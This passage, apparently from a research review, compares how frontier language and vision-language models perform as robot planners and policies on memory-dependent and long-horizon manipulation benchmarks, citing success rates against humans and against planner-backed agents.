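DELTA and LLM-REGRESS were compared with GPT-4o, and Tru-POMDP and RoVLaP with GPT-4.1. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) shows how much models alone have improved. In a test of 16 kinds of task that separates choosing steps from motor control, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 77.8% and people 90.5%. Corrections for particular tasks raised GPT-6 Astra's average to 94.6%. One of the largest gains, from 28% to 100%, was on a task that requires picking highlighted objects.

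Long tasks have also become less of an obstacle. In the simulated tests of *LADDER* (2026), a low-level robot policy on its own completed 89.6% of tasks with one subgoal but only 12.5% with ten. GPT-Policy, the best agent in the comparison, fell only from 85.4% to 76.0%. DELTA's lead over GPT-4o was largest on long tasks with dependent steps, so a current model would probably narrow that lead, as newer models caught up with planner-backed agents in ALFWorld.
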